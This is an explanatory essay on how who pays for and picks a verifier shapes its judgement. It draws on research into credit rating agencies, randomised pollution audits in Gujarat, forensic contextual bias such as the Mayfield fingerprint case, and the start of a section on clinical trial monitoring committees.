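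A one-standard-deviation increase in the business an issuer gave an agency, roughly a fourfold increase, was associated with a 41% better rating. For an average deal, the implied extra interest fell by about 0.04 percentage points from a base of 0.10. The effect appeared at all three agencies and was larger for deals with many tranches and for those issued in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. This does not prove that agencies did favours for issuers, because issuers might have taken more business to whichever agency's methods suited their deals. Selection rather than payment would then explain the inflated grades, but investors would have received the same grades.

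Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares two teams within one agency, so the choice of agency does not affect the comparison. The ratings team dealt with the banks and helped bring in business, and the surveillance team took over once the CDO was on the market. Both teams used the same model, so any difference came from their inputs. In 355 CDOs whose first surveillance report appeared within 180 days of the rating, the surveillance team assumed a higher correlation between defaults in 59% of cases and a lower one in 39%. It judged the asset pool to be at least one notch worse in 37% of cases and at least one notch better in only 10%.

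The surveillance team's extra caution was justified, because the further its estimate of correlation rose above the ratings team's, the worse the AAA tranches later performed. Griffin and Tang considered whether the pools had changed between the two reports, but they found similar gaps in pools that were already nearly complete, and in the years before the mortgage market turned. By the surveillance team's estimates, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for the grade. The agency published the ratings team's answer and does not seem to have acted on the surveillance team's. Both teams worked for the same agency, which was paid by the same issuers, so separating staff from the client improved their estimates even though the source of their salaries had not changed.

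The agencies have argued that inflated ratings were confined to complicated mortgage products. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this on a simpler market, corporate loans whose interest rate rises when an agency downgrades the borrower. On a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, while a downgrade to A− could have cost it about $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its clients' interests would be equally willing to make either downgrade.

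Across 1,988 loans made between 2000 and 2016, rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. They downgraded the average borrower in 2.6% of quarters, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the cost of a downgrade reduced that chance by 0.67 percentage points, or about a quarter. The effect was stronger for more profitable clients and when the agency's rating was the one that set the interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana found no such pattern in loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade costs the borrower nothing extra.

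Ratings shopping is a poor explanation for these results because the borrower had already chosen its agency. The pattern also held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different quarters of the same loan, after the borrower had agreed to the terms. This counts against the possibility that managers chose loans with harsher penalties because they were confident of avoiding a downgrade.

In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle a US government case over its ratings of mortgage products, and renewed its commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no weakening of the pattern over the next seven quarters, or in the years after the 2008 crisis. Their data end in December 2016, the month before Moody's settled for $864 million, so they do not cover how agencies behaved after both settlements.

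The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem and discounted the ratings, as a reader might discount a dependent verifier's approval. Their spread over the benchmark rate was about 6% larger when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Much of this extra interest disappeared when the banks sold the loans to investors such as mutual funds, who often know less, though Herpfer and Maturana could follow only 75 loans into that market.

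### Would another payer do better?

From 1971 to June 1974, Moody's charged issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. Research cited in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) found that Moody's gave systematically higher ratings during this period, and that S&P's ratings rose to match when it began charging issuers too. The timing suggests that charging issuers caused the increase. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, and S&P could have been too harsh when investors paid for its ratings.

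Kashyap and Kovrijnykh model a rating agency that reports honestly but must work to find out whether a project is sound. Its customers cannot see how hard it works, so they can only make its fee depend on the rating and on how the project turns out. The agency works less and makes more mistakes when the firm orders the rating than when investors do, but investors order ratings even when the information is not worth its cost. Which arrangement is better for society therefore depends on how promising the project looks beforehand. Competition makes matters worse by lowering fees, which reduces effort. The results support issuer-pays only to a limited extent, because the model leaves out shopping for ratings and assumes that the firm knows no more about its own project than anyone else.

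Lucas, a former analyst at Moody's, argues that ending the issuer-pays model would not make ratings accurate, and uses the collapse of the subprime market (mortgages for borrowers with poor credit) as a test. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 and virtually none after 2007. S&P could then no longer win new fees by keeping old ratings high, and it had a damaged reputation to repair. Yet in April 2008, when the bank UBS expected losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of market indices, S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, the safer half of its scale. That July, UBS named 257 bonds it expected to be total losses. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade, and all 257 eventually defaulted.

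Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to do better. For decades sellers had paid S&P whether or not its analysis was good, so the skill had brought in no extra money. On this account, the issuer-pays model caused the failure, but removing it would not restore the skill. Lucas worked at UBS in this period and cites his own notes for the forecasts, so he is partly judging S&P against his own work, although the defaults confirmed the forecasts.

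An agency has reasons other than new fees to avoid downgrades, such as the embarrassment of admitting how wrong its original ratings were. Griffin and Tang's results also count against Lucas. Efing and Hau identify the agency in that study as S&P, and its surveillance staff were making better estimates than the ratings team before the crash. S&P therefore had some skill in-house but ignored it. But even the surveillance team's figures implied only about 5% more risk in the average pool, far too little to foresee the crash. Incentives probably did some harm to the ratings, and a shared failure to imagine a national fall in house prices did much more.

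Lucas also blames the rules that required ratings. From 1933 American regulators made banks hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, and later rules used ratings to limit what insurers, pension funds and money market funds could safely or cheaply own. A fund that could not buy risky corporate loans could buy a AAA tranche backed by a pool of them, and earn more interest than on an ordinary AAA bond. Such investors gain from an inflated rating, at least until the losses arrive, so they have no reason to desert a lenient agency. This undermines the argument from reputation. A senior Moody's executive warned US regulators in 1995 that official use of ratings let agencies sell a kind of licence even after investors stopped trusting them. Congress removed ratings from most federal financial rules in 2010, after the crash.

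### Attempts at repair in the United States

Several reforms changed only one part of the arrangement. In 2006 Congress made it easier for new agencies to enter the market, hoping that competition would improve ratings. Lucas notes that a newcomer without a track record had little to offer an issuer except a higher grade, and a later *Wall Street Journal* analysis of about 30,000 ratings found that the challengers tended to grade higher than the established firms. In 2008 the three big agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their previews of mortgage bonds, so that a strict agency would earn something even if it lost the job. But arrangers still chose which agencies to ask. They had no reason to pay for a preview from an agency they knew to be strict, and Lucas writes that they did not pay for one.

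Senator Al Franken proposed that a government body, rather than the seller, pick the rating agency for each structured bond. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and then adopt it unless the commission chose an alternative. In December 2012, SEC staff recommended more research before any decision, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). According to the law firm Orrick, the staff's report compared an assignment system with two milder options, changing an existing programme for sharing data with agencies the issuer had not hired and finding other ways to pay for ratings, and proposed a roundtable as the next step.

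The proposal had still not been adopted when Lucas criticised it in 2023. He expects an agency with guaranteed work at a fixed fee to cut its costs rather than improve its analysis. He would instead cap an agency's income from issuers at its income from selling research to investors. This would be a drastic change, because issuers' fees are now about 20 times as large. In their 2025 paper, Herpfer and Maturana still describe the rated company as the one that pays, so the issuer-pays model appears largely unchanged as of 2026.

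### The Gujarat experiment

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tried random assignment, which American regulators never did. Since 1996 a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports.

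Few people believed the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

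- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
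- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, which gave the researchers a measure of actual pollution under both systems.

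Under the old system, auditors' reports greatly understated pollution. They showed 7% of plants exceeding the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks showed 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

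The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. The most telling comparison is within the audit firms that worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second). These firms reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Neither better auditors nor the extra income can explain this difference, because the firms were the same and could have spent the income on careful work at all their plants.

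Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups, including those that had submitted no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

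The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

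Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

### Which part did the work

Every plant under the new system had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid centrally, received a higher fee and had their work back-checked. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accuracy. Comparing these plants with the others measures the effect of the whole package, but it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked if plants had still paid their auditors, or whether back-checks alone would have been enough. Testing just four of these elements in every combination would have meant sixteen groups of about thirty plants each, too small to detect any but very large effects.

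There is some tentative evidence about the separate effects of two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not jump at other plants. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all those plants at the same time, so something else that changed for them then could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked also became more accurate at plants still under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the risk of a back-check mattered in itself.

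They also doubt that the parts would do much separately. If plants chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers, even with some back-checks. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still be tempted to invent the readings. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no more work, or hand some of it back to the plant. American experience with credit ratings fits this reasoning. The New York agreement changed how agencies earned money from previews but still let the arranger choose the agency. S&P's surveillance team did something close to back-checks, but the agency attached no apparent consequences to them. Neither case is an experiment, but both suggest that copying only the cheapest part of the Gujarat system may not work.

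The package also depended on pollution being easy to measure. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and take a reading that showed whether the auditor had been roughly right. A rating agency's estimate that a bond has a tiny chance of default can't be checked so quickly, though a second team can repeat the analysis. The researchers ran the scheme for only two years, which may have been too short for the back-checkers to begin colluding with the auditors. A pollution auditor can also start at an unfamiliar factory with little preparation, whereas a financial auditor may need a long time to learn a client's books. For such work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years, which would preserve its knowledge but also give it longer to grow close to the client.

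## What shapes the verifier's judgement: forensic science

A pollution auditor in Gujarat could read the true figure off an instrument and then decide whether to report it. A fingerprint examiner has no instrument that shows whether two prints match, so the finding is the examiner's opinion that the patterns are alike enough. A detail of the case or a colleague's view can change that opinion without the examiner noticing. Researchers call this shift contextual bias when the information is irrelevant to the test. It can affect an honest examiner on a fixed salary, so changing who picks or pays the verifier would not remove it.

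### How examiners compare fingerprints

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), describes the four steps that FBI examiners follow, known as ACE-V:

1. Analysis. The examiner studies the latent print, a mark from a crime scene that is often smudged or incomplete, and notes the features that are clear enough to use. Most are points where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two.
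2. Comparison. The examiner sets the latent print beside an exemplar, a clean print from a known person, and looks for the same features in the same positions, counting the ridges between them.
3. Evaluation. The examiner decides that the prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the evidence is inconclusive.
4. Verification. A second examiner repeats the comparison.

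In 2004 the American professional standard required only "sufficient" agreement between fingerprints, though many laboratories were comfortable with eight shared features. A single real difference was supposed to rule out a match, but examiners had to judge whether a difference was real or came from smudging.

The exemplar may come from a suspect the police already have or from a computer search. At the time, the FBI's database held the prints of more than 47 million people, and a search returned the closest candidates. If the person who left the print was not in the database, the examiner still received the most similar prints from people who had nothing to do with the crime.

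### How knowledge of the case gets in

Some background information helps a fingerprint examiner. A print from a curved bottle may look distorted, for example, so the examiner needs to know what surface it came from. Thompson, in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value*, uses a definition of task-relevant information from the National Commission on Forensic Science, a former US advisory body. Let E be what the examiner sees, H the hypothesis that both prints have the same source, and A the alternative that they do not. Contextual information, CI, is relevant to the task if P(E | H, CI) differs from P(E | H), or if P(E | A, CI) differs from P(E | A). A confession makes it more likely that the suspect touched the bottle, but it is not task-relevant because it does not change the print that the suspect's finger, or anyone else's, would leave on the glass.

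Examiners nevertheless learn much that fails the test. The suspect's criminal record appears in more than 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination, according to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025). *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* points out that in some police forces the same person collects marks at the scene and later searches for their source. Investigators may already have told that person which surfaces interest them and why. At the verification stage, the second examiner usually knows what the first one decided.

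Some practitioners defend the use of context, arguing that it makes examiners right more often. Most people who confess are guilty, so an examiner who leans towards a match after a confession will usually lean the right way. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of the field, responds with Thompson's finding that a lower threshold for declaring a match can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

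Suppose an examiner who sees only the prints declares a match for 90% of pairs from the same finger and 1% of pairs from different fingers. A declared match is then 90 times likelier if the suspect left the print than if somebody else did. Now suppose that hearing about a confession raises the two rates to 95% and 5%. The examiner catches a few more true matches, but a declared match is now only 19 times likelier if the suspect left the print. The jury also hears about the confession and counts it as separate evidence, although it has already influenced the match. The examiner is then somewhat like Goldman's disciple, who repeats the guru, because the declared match partly repeats evidence the jury already has.

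### The Madrid fingerprint

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag connected with the attack and sent images of it to the FBI. An examiner named Green ran a database search, and on March 19 the laboratory identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match. Their unit chief, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed.

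The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, and Wieners flew to Madrid to argue for the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. Kenneth Moses, an expert the court appointed to review the match independently, also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. But on May 19 the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud as the source. Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

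The Inspector General's office, in the chapter of its 2006 review titled *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, put much of the blame on an unusual resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints, which had as many as ten features in the same relative positions. But Green's chart showed fifteen points of agreement, and the other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They had little or no support in the latent print when the investigators looked at it alone, and none was among the seven features Green had marked for the computer search before seeing Mayfield's prints. Green had apparently found them on Mayfield's clean print and then read them into the blurred latent print.

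This kind of bias comes from the exemplar itself, so it can occur without a confession or a criminal record. An examiner has to see the exemplar to compare the prints, but can record the features of the latent print first, so that later additions stand out. A panel of seven fingerprint specialists convened by the FBI found that Green had started the search before completing the analysis.

The same panel thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later checks, and several members wrote that the verifiers were not expected to disagree. The Inspector General's office, however, did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning, but he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints rather than rely on digital copies. Moses,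 who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, had also made the same mistake.

Moses's agreement is a weaker defence of the procedure than it seems because, although he worked independently of the FBI, he knew what it had concluded. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". But the reason he gave was that he had never seen two people's prints share eight features, and an examiner who didn't know the FBI's conclusion might have reasoned the same way. The case therefore does not show whether a blind check, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's answer, would have saved Mayfield.

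The laboratory's wider record is more damaging. Any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had to go to the unit chief. Wieners had held that post since 2001 and, in thousands of identifications, had never had a disagreement to resolve. An outsider could not tell whether examiners were careful because they knew a colleague would check their work, or whether the colleagues were approving almost anything. Wieners also admitted that respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

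Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The laboratory did not know this when it made the identification, but it did by the time the Spanish police objected. Wieners told the investigators that the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism if the match had been to somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. Irrelevant knowledge seems to have made the laboratory less likely to correct a mistake it had already made.

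The Spanish police made the check that worked. They rejected the FBI's conclusion despite knowing it, so knowing a colleague's answer does not force a verifier to agree. They also had their own examiners and kept looking for another source, and because they answered to a different government, the FBI laboratory could not order them to stop.

After the case, the laboratory said it would introduce blind verification with decoys, which are pairs of prints that do not match, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Without decoys, hiding the first examiner's conclusion would achieve little, because a verifier who receives only declared matches can guess that conclusion.

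### Experiments with examiners

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested whether misleading context could change fingerprint experts' judgements. They recruited five experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the next year. For each expert, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then showed each participant their old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone.

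Only one of the five again declared a match. Three now said that the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. All five had unlimited time, their usual equipment and an explicit instruction to ignore the background information, but the instruction was not enough to keep it from influencing them.

Five people are too few to show how common the problem is, though Dror and colleagues reply that even one susceptible expert in five would have serious implications for the courts. The experiment also had no group that saw its old prints again without the misleading story. Experts sometimes contradict themselves after five years for no particular reason, so the context may not have caused all four changes. The story was also about as strong as such a story can be, and a milder manipulation had a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and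 Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another early experiment, in which examiners changed 17% of their own past judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, studied the situation that Massey had faced. They gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen also received conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally known expert, twelve received conclusions from an ordinary trained examiner, and fifteen, the control group, received only the prints. The specialists who saw someone else's conclusions became more cautious, reaching fewer definite conclusions than the control group and making fewer errors. Medical students in the same experiment were easier to sway and made many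 more mistakes.

This is the best evidence against the view that verifiers simply copy the earlier answer. Knowing that answer could still do harm, because it may make a verifier too cautious to confirm a true match. In both experiments, the extra information made experts less willing to declare a match. Neither shows context leading an expert to declare a false match, the error that led to Mayfield's detention.

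Researchers have since found similar effects in many other kinds of forensic work. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, who counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The count does not measure how often this bias changes the outcome of a real case.

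In firearms examination, experts compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that the odds of a second examiner disagreeing with the first were five times higher when the second worked blind, without knowing the first's conclusion. This suggests that much of the usual agreement comes from knowing that conclusion, though it doesn't show that blind verifiers are more accurate. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification because it tends to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result. They concede that researchers still need to establish how well blind verification works. They also mention a 2024 Rhode Island case in which three examiners all declared a match that was impossible, because the items came from different types of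 gun.

### Loyalty to the side that hires

Expert witnesses often also know who hired them, another irrelevant fact. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether this biases their judgement. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two scales for assessing sex offenders, in return for some paid work a few weeks later. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 took the training and 108 came back. A retired lawyer, claiming to work for the prosecution with half of them and for the defence with the rest, spent about 15 minutes telling them about a large legal case. They all then scored the same three main files from real past cases. Only four guessed that the lawyer's case was fictional.

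On the Psychopathy Checklist, a 40-point scale that leaves much to the scorer's judgement, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairings. Ordinary variation between scorers should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. A score of 30 usually marks an offender as dangerous, so a six-point difference can change that classification. The gap was smaller on the second scale, the Static-99, which is more standardised. Murrie noted that not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

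In real trials, a lawyer can look for an expert who already holds a convenient opinion. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that studies of actual cases therefore cannot show whether experts favour a side out of loyalty or were selected because they already agreed with it. The experiment could separate the two because the researchers assigned the sides. It found that loyalty had a substantial effect after one short meeting, even though the experts had no reason to fear being dropped for a disappointing answer. In court, selection and repeat business would probably add to this effect.

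When Murrie and colleagues sent the participants their scores, few thought the results applied to them. Public employees thought private practitioners would be the ones vulnerable to bias, and older and younger experts blamed each other. An expert's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore poor evidence that the expert is impartial.

Later experiments have had less consistent results. In a study by McAuliff and Arter (2016), summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, 100 experts on child witnesses reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old. When the interview was reasonably sound, experts planned to focus their testimony on points that favoured whichever side had approached them. They showed no such preference when the police had asked badly leading questions. Which side had approached them did not significantly change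 how they rated the interview's quality or the child's accuracy.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found something similar with 159 German psychologists and psychology students. The participants read an ambiguous file on suspected child abuse and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the allegation was true. Those who thought the victim's lawyer had hired them averaged about 27, compared with about 20 for those who thought the defence had. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the researchers recruited fewer people than the 206 they had planned. The side participants believed had hired them did significantly affect which evidence they called most important.

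Half of the participants had also used a structured method from intelligence analysis, scoring each piece of evidence against several rival explanations, but it did not reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier experiments in which asking people to consider both sides, or giving them alternative scenarios, did not help either. These results, along with the failure of Dror's instruction to ignore the context, favour keeping biasing information from experts over asking them to resist it. For instance, an intermediary could send an expert the file without saying which side had asked for the opinion.

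### The proposal to free laboratories from the police

In 2009 a committee convened on Congress's order published the National Academy of Sciences report *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It recommended removing all public forensic laboratories from the administrative control of police forces and prosecutors' offices. The committee reasoned that science is best done in a scientific setting, and that people answering a question for a particular case sometimes face pressure to sacrifice proper method for speed. It also called for research into contextual bias, citing the experiment by Dror and colleagues, but said that nobody yet had the evidence to judge how large the problem was. Nobody had yet tested whether reorganising the whole field, as the committee proposed, would reduce the bias.

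Pressure can also come through a laboratory's budget. In a 2013 article, Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks pointed out that some American states funded crime laboratories partly through fees on convicted defendants. North Carolina law, for example, set a $600 fee where a state laboratory's work had contributed to the case, while a result that cleared the suspect brought in no such fee. Koppl and Sacks identified this incentive but did not measure its effect on any laboratory's findings. A salaried examiner may never think about the fee, but a manager who sets the budget might. Moving such a laboratory out of the police department would not remove the incentive unless the funding also changed.

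By 2026 few jurisdictions had followed the recommendation. The committee had wanted a new National Institute of Forensic Science to pay states and cities to separate their laboratories, but Congress never created it. Houston made its laboratory independent in 2014. UT News' *It's Time for an Independent Crime Lab in Austin* (2017) urged Austin to do the same, which it did in 2021. But Police Chief Magazine's *Rethinking the Ownership of Crime Labs* reports that police chiefs manage hundreds of American crime laboratories. Britain may be moving in the opposite direction. The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* reports that the forensic scientist Angela Gallop has told the policing minister that plans to put the field further under police control would be "a major misstep".

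### The case against separation

*Potential Unintended Consequences of the Movement Toward Forensic Laboratory Independence* (2015), published in *Police Quarterly*, objects that the committee thought too much about convicting the innocent and too little about letting the guilty go. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. The paper also warns that a separate laboratory could communicate less with detectives, so that evidence would go missing or arrive without a clear question for the laboratory.

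The critics' main example is the sexual assault kit, a set of swabs and other samples that medical staff collect from a victim. A survey of 120 laboratories and more than 1,600 police departments in 2002 and 2003 found nearly 170,000 kits that police had never sent to a laboratory. Few people knew how many there were. When Houston began dealing with its own untested kits, police, prosecutors, nurses and laboratory staff had to plan together, because each batch of test results created new work for detectives. The critics make a similar point about a national database of marks on bullets and cartridge cases. A match is useful only if the laboratory's report reaches the right detective in time, and detectives' feedback helps the laboratory improve.

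Untested kits piled up while police forces ran many of the laboratories, so shared ownership had not kept police and laboratories in touch. Getting the kits tested required a reliable tracking system and someone with the duty to request tests, and a separate laboratory could have both. But the critics are right that a laboratory leaving the police has to replace the informal contact it loses, and that doing so costs money.

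Their point about trading one error for another also applies to blinding. In the invented example, hiding the confession from the examiner loses 5 true matches in every 100 pairs of prints from the same finger and prevents 4 false matches in every 100 pairs from different fingers. The lost matches do less harm than they seem to, because the jury still hears the confession. An innocent suspect who has falsely confessed has no similar protection against a false match.

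### Houston and Washington

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its staff with fake cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center studied the way evidence normally arrives in each section, then prepared samples with matching packaging and paperwork. Its quality staff submit these among the real cases. The programme covers toxicology, drugs, firearms, fingerprints, biology, and digital and audio-visual evidence. Because examiners cannot tell which cases are fake, the results show how staff perform in ordinary work, including any mistakes in storing and labelling evidence.

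Blind verification may catch a mistake in a real case, but two examiners can agree and both be wrong, and nobody knows the true answer. Blind test samples don't help any particular suspect, but they let the quality staff, who know the answers, count the errors. Test samples resemble the back-checks in Gujarat in this respect.

Most accredited laboratories rely on proficiency tests that examiners know to be tests. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and commercial tests also tend to be easy. Scurich and Albright quote the president of a major supplier as acknowledging commercial pressure to make them easier. Rating agencies felt similar pressure from the sellers of bonds. Examiners' error rates on the supplier's firearms tests are usually 1% or less. In 2023, however, about 280 examiners received bullets from a known gun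 and four other bullets, none fired from that gun. One of the four was plainly from a different type of gun. For the other three, examiners declared a false match 19% of the time and answered "inconclusive" about half the time. A committee of the examiners' own professional association found that some had let expectations or irrelevant information influence them.

Houston's firearms examiners did better in their early blind tests, declaring no false matches, though they left many comparisons inconclusive. The laboratory is both independent and blind-tested, so we cannot tell from its record which arrangement accounts for the results. The blind-testing programme does not require independence, because a police laboratory could submit fake cases in the same way if its managers were willing to learn and publish the results.

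Washington, DC, opened its Department of Forensic Sciences in 2012 as a city agency outside the police. Its firearms examiners linked cartridge cases from two killings to a single gun. Outside examiners hired by prosecutors concluded that two guns had been used. A panel commissioned by the prosecutors then accused the department's managers of altering the results of a re-examination to hide the conflict. In 2021 the department lost its accreditation and had to send work to other laboratories. It regained accreditation for biology and chemistry at the end of 2023.

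The managers in Washington did not report to a police chief, but they still had the laboratory's reputation to protect. The prosecutors, whose influence the separation was meant to remove, exposed the problem by paying for a second opinion. They could do so because the cartridge cases still existed and because they had the money and standing to demand a fresh examination, both of which many defendants lack.

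### What separation and blinding can each do

When a forensic laboratory is separated from the police, a police chief can no longer cut its budget or discipline an examiner over an unwelcome result, or delay the result's release. This protects a finding once an examiner has made it, and it gives staff who report pressure from detectives a manager who is not a police officer. But a request form that mentions the suspect's criminal record affects an examiner in an independent laboratory the same way it affects one in a police station. The available evidence for separation is limited to arguments and the experience of a few cities, with no comparison of error rates before and after.

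Blinding changes what the examiner knows when judging, and the experiments support it more directly. It is also cheaper, since a case manager in a police laboratory can remove the irrelevant pages from a file and hide the first examiner's answer from the second. It cannot correct for a resemblance that would fool any examiner, such as the one between Mayfield's fingerprint and Daoud's. It also cannot stop a manager from burying a result, as the panel said had happened in Washington. A laboratory that wants protection from both its clients and its own expectations therefore needs both arrangements, but it can usually introduce blinding without waiting for a legislature.

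## Who controls the evidence: clinical trial monitoring

A forensic laboratory can protect its examiners' judgement by hiding irrelevant information from them. Drug trials also hide relevant information from the party making the claim, the trial's sponsor. The sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, designs and pays for the trial and gains if the drug works. While the trial is running, the sponsor generally does not know which group of patients is doing better. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, does know, even though the sponsor chose and pays its members.

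In a drug trial, the verifier has the evidence that the claimant most wants to see. A bond issuer, like a trial sponsor, chooses and pays its verifier, but it knows at least as much about the bond as the rating agency does.

### How a committee works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, describes the usual procedure in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The guidance is not binding and practice varies, but a typical committee works like this:

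1. The sponsor appoints the members. There may be as few as three, mostly doctors who specialise in the disease, with at least one statistician. Doctors who are treating patients in the trial should not serve, because knowing the early results could change how they recruit and monitor those patients.
2. The sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter. It sets out when the committee will meet, who may see the results and who may attend each part of a meeting.
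3. A statistician, ideally one with no part in running the trial, prepares interim results for each treatment group. The printed report may call the groups A and B, with the key sent separately in case somebody mislays the report.
4. In an open session, the committee and the sponsor's staff discuss recruitment, dropouts and other figures for the trial as a whole.
5. In a closed session, the members and the statistician compare the treatment groups and check the results against stopping rules that the sponsor and the committee agreed beforehand.
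6. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change, pause or stop the trial. Usually it recommends continuing and gives no figures. If it wants a change, it passes on only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.
7. The sponsor accepts or declines the recommendation, and the FDA rarely, if ever, tells it which to do. After the trial, the FDA may ask for the committee's minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

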